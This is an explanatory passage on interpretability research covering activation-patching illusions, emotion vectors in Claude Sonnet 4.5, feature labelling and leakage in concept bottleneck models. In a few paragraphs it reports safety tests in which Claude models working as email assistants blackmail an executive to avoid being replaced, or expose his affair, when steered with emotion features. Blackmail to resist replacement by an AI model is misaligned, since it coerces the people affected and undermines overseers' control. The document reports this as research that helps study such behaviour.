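Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that has no influence by itself, like the first unit in the tiny network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without such a part, and the researchers regard it as genuine.

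*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats such directions as facts about how networks store information. It applies the same test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is genuine. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, whereas patching the whole direction gives 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a real feature.

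Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in GPT-2's neuron layer changed the name the model chose only 4.2% of the time, which they call a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often share a task, so a single part still matters if changing it removes half of the model's preference for one name over the other.

The reply shows that the splitting test can't settle the question alone. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think it implausible that this happens in as many layers as their results suggest. Anyone who finds a direction by training it to change the output should therefore also patch the whole layer, and be suspicious if patching the direction alone has a much larger effect.

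Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the concern by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches relied on them. They trained directions to change the next word between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". With the three kinds of pathway that produce abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathway. For choosing between "is" and "are", the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

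Measuring how far the patched activations were from normal ones didn't reveal these cases. For the pronouns, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than genuine patches. A better check was to rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it had in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods failed this check, except in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen stopped the training from using the most obvious directions. In that case, about 30% of successful patches on "is" and "are" depended on abnormal activity. But the check caught at most 2.6% of cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unusual, so nobody knows how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models.

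### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, combined several of these checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and averaged its activations over the stories for each word. From each average they subtracted the mean across all the emotions, then removed directions that vary strongly in neutral text. The resulting vectors activated on fitting passages in other documents, and followed meaning even when the wording barely changed. As a user's stated dose of a painkiller rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

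To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model with the vectors while it processed half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

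Across 35 vectors, the correlation measured without steering predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than one successful vector would be. Steering at the same strength had different effects depending on the emotion, so general disruption can't explain the result. But the added vectors were large, half as long as a typical activation. The experiment shows that the vectors can change the model's choices, but not how much they contribute without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results don't show that the model feels anything.

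The same vectors affected harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

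The "anger" feature shows why researchers should test a feature at several strengths. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten with. A test at only one strength could have suggested either that anger increases blackmail or that it doesn't.

### Two features for "green"

Features with nearly identical labels can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features of a language model that both activate on "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

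The two features differed in which later features they influence. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green", while the second connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The first test had failed because the feature's label was too broad and the prompt did not test what the feature does.

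To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
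|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Labels are usually based on the texts that activate a feature, but those texts were barely better than guessing for predicting the feature's effect. Downstream connections helped, but the best score was still far from 0. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. An auditor would face a harder task because a real set of candidates may contain several features that matter, or none.

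The researchers also used the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, with a similar blackmail test. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model commit blackmail, while steering with the others had no effect.

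## Training a model on named concepts and checking for leaks

Researchers can choose the concepts first and train a network to use them, rather than training the network and then working out what its features mean. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human-chosen concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts only. For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "striped wing" and "hooked beak", then use the scores to name the species.

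Training a model on named concepts fixes the names of its scores in advance, but not what the scores contain. In concept leakage, a score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for. Unlike target leakage, this can leave the predictions valid, because the extra information comes from the photograph itself, but it makes the explanation wrong.

### Concepts first, answer second

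Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and wrote the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept stage g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the final stage f turns those scores into the answer. Training requires the true concept values c as well as the true answers y. There are three ways to do it:

- Independent: train g to predict c from x, and separately train f to predict y from the true c.
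- Sequential: train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
- Joint: train both together to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C the error in each concept, and λ the weight given to the concepts.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

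| Model | X-rays, root-mean-square error | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and joint training closed more than half of the accuracy gap on the birds. But only joint training lets the answer influence the concept scores, so some of its advantage could come from leakage.

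### How 0.51 and 0.59 can identify a species

Suppose there are 100 photographs each of two species, both with striped wings. The concept stage gives "striped wing" a score of 0.51 for every bird of species A and 0.59 for every bird of species B. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept stage is correct for all 200 photographs. The final stage can then tell the species apart with a cut-off of 0.55, even though both have striped wings. A user would see only that the model had found a striped wing and named the right bird.

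*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept scores can leak information about the task even when the concepts are irrelevant to it. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and their true values could give only 50% accuracy. They trained the concept stage without reference to the task, then trained the final stage on its scores, and the final stage was right 69% of the time.

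The scores were useful because they reflected how an image looked, not only whether it showed a 4 or a 5. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. In another of their tests, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, yet a jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding information about the third number in the two concept scores. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the slot didn't reliably capture that concept.

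In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) returned to the knee X-rays and trained models with one concept at a time. They compared these with a model that received the concept's true value. The table shows the prediction errors for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
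| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model predicted severity almost as well as with all ten concepts, and far better than the concept's true value can predict it. Its single score must therefore have carried much more information than the concept. Sequentially trained models also predicted severity better than the true value did for nine of the ten concepts, though usually by a smaller margin, which fits the result with the digits. The ten true values together predict severity well (last column), so most of the models' remaining error came from mistakes in predicting the concepts from the X-rays rather than from a poor list of concepts.

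### Rounding the scores

The simplest check for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1, retrain the final stage on the rounded scores and measure how much accuracy drops. In the bird example, 0.51 and 0.59 both become 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data in which the concepts held no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with the raw scores but fell to about 50% with the rounded ones.

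Rounding can also lower accuracy by discarding legitimate uncertainty, so a drop doesn't always mean leakage. If a branch hides half of the wing, 0.55 may be a fair estimate of the chance that the wing is striped, and the final stage should treat that estimate differently from 0.99. The same study therefore also averaged rounded predictions over many runs, switching off random parts of the network in each. This kept accuracy near 50% where the concepts were uninformative and improved it on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

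A small loss of accuracy after rounding the concept values to yes or no doesn't prove that the names are right either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no values for a modest number of meaningless concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Twenty such values have more than a million possible combinations, so rounding is a much stricter check for five concepts than for 200.

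### Correcting a concept by hand

A bottleneck lets a user correct the concept scores behind a prediction. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur, she can change that score and let the final stage recalculate the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true labels, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were corrected, because its final stage was trained on true values. In a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01 instead of 1), corrections slightly increased the error.

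The bird example shows how leakage can cause this. Changing "striped wing" from 0.51 to its true value of 1 moves every bird of species A past the cut-off of 0.55, so the model classifies it as species B.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into a score:

S = A − A*.

A* is the model's accuracy after someone corrects every concept, and A is the accuracy of a similar final stage trained on the true concepts from the start. Two joint models of pictures of 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, both had accuracies of 1.000 for the concepts and for the answers, so the usual measures couldn't distinguish them. But S was 0 for the model with λ = 0.1 and 0.674 for the model with λ = 0.01, whose accuracy fell to about 33% when every concept was corrected.

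In practice, users will correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial correction on the bird photographs in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, using lists of 50 concepts and models with an extra unlabelled channel for whatever the list missed. An existing training method, which rewards good predictions once every concept is correct, made full correction slightly helpful on average. But when they corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders.

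They then added a training penalty for each harmful step,

max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)),

where S is now the set of concepts already corrected, i is the next one, and ℓ is the prediction error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. The average worst increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harmful steps were therefore common but small, at least for these birds.

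Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its final prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose severity is the sum of two concepts whose true values are 2 and 1. A model that predicts 1 and 2 still gets the right total of 3, but correcting only the first concept changes the total to 4. A bad result after correcting every concept is therefore better evidence of leakage than a bad result after correcting only some.

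Responding well to corrections doesn't rule out leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves much more room for extra information. They often respond well to corrections because their training includes corrections. But Parisini and colleagues point out that these models' accuracy on the bird data stays essentially the same when researchers remove up to 90% of the concepts, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to the predictions.

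### Measuring the extra information

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly, by comparing what the scores reveal with what the true concepts reveal. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

I is mutual information, as before, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone sees the concepts. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. "Striped wing" is true of both, so its true value provides 0 bits about the species, while scores of 0.51 and 0.59 provide 1 bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

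Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

ICL is positive if the scores for beak shape and wing colour rise and fall together even though the two are unrelated in real birds. Researchers average both measures over all the concepts or pairs.

Across eight datasets, CTL correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the loss of accuracy after correction, and ICL at 0.41 to 0.86. The measures also helped identify causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

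These numbers are estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that the stability of their information-based measure depended on the classifier used to calculate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler method, which trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted scores. If the classifier trained on the scores performs better, the method counts the difference as leakage.

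A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for ECBM, with one training run for each. ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information about the answer. CTL should therefore be reported alongside evidence that changing the concepts changes the answer.

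Researchers can also penalise leakage during training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this reduced task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, so most of it remained.

### Concept lists from a language model

Labelling every image by hand is expensive, so many newer systems get their concepts from a language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a dataset with 100 object classes. GPT-3.5 generated about 26 concepts per class, and a program removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to a class name, leaving about 17 per class. A model such as CLIP can then score how well each image matches each phrase, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

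Concept lists written by language models often contain concepts that no image could show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts listed for photographs of skin lesions. General lists prepared in advance can work better. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), they outperformed language-model lists by two to three percentage points on four image networks.

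A model can classify images accurately using meaningless concepts if the list of concepts is long enough. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random words from the dictionary. With 512 entries, the model was as accurate with random words as with the descriptions, but with 64 it was far less accurate with random words.

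The number of concepts matters because 512 sufficiently different phrases can preserve all the information in 512 activations, whatever the phrases mean. Suppose a network represents an image with just two activations, 3 and 1, and the scores for two meaningless concepts are their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. The final stage can recover the activations as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, then classify the image as if there were no bottleneck.

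*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding. On a standard image dataset, several methods with meaningful concepts only marginally outperformed equally long lists of random directions. A more revealing test used artificial pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The researchers replaced the learned final stage with the correct rule for naming an object from its concepts, such as "red, striped and square means red striped square". If the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, this rule should name the objects correctly.

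| Source of concept labels | Accuracy, learned final stage | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels, but on very different pictures | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing would score 0.03, so with Grounding DINO's labels the names were almost useless, although the learned final stage made practically no mistakes. This is an extreme case, because the detector learned from natural photographs and these images were geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The random errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but consistent errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, don't average out.

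The way a program assigns concept labels can also reveal an image's class. De Santis and colleagues examined a method that looks for each concept only in images of the classes it belongs to. If "hooked beak" can be marked as present only in photographs of hawks, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning "hawk". With this method, a model using random words as concepts matched the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per decision. When the program instead checked every concept on every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

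Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision helps contain leakage. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of the total contribution to a class. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three, because 6 + 3 + 0.6 is 96% of the total. In their own method, a sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in an ordinary network, and GPT-4.1 names them and labels about 1,000 images for each. On the bird data, real names clearly beat random words with about five concepts per decision, but the two were similar with ten or more.

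### What the bottleneck costs and what it buys

Labelling ten concepts on each of 36,369 X-rays takes more than 360,000 labels. This effort is less wasteful than the total suggests, because radiologists already assess these concepts to grade arthritis, and Koh and colleagues' sequential model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the X-rays. Labelling with a language model is much cheaper, though its labels then need checking too. De Santis and colleagues paid about $0.16 per concept for naming and labelling, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

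The loss of accuracy depends on how strictly the model keeps to its concepts. De Santis and colleagues' models, which used about five concepts per decision, scored 73.7% on birds and 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.2% for the ordinary networks. But users get short explanations and scores they can correct. Concepts can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species a typical background in training and changed it in testing, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48%.

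Researchers disagree about whether a model should leak when its concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists nearly always omit something. For example, a list meant to identify reptiles might omit "scales". Banning leakage then makes the model less accurate, and its concepts still can't fully explain the answer. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and correcting its concepts still improves it, and argues that training can encourage this. Verghese and colleagues' results show that the test should include partial corrections as well as full ones.

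Parisini and colleagues give an example where even useful leakage would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information and change the treatment for the wrong reason.

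They recommend testing the list of concepts before building the model, by training several classifiers on the true concept values alone. If even flexible classifiers do badly, the list is missing information needed for the task. For a decision like the cancer treatment, it would be better to add the missing concept or give up the bottleneck than to let another concept's score encode that information. For sorting bird photographs, some leakage may be acceptable in exchange for accuracy, provided nobody presents the concept scores as the full explanation.
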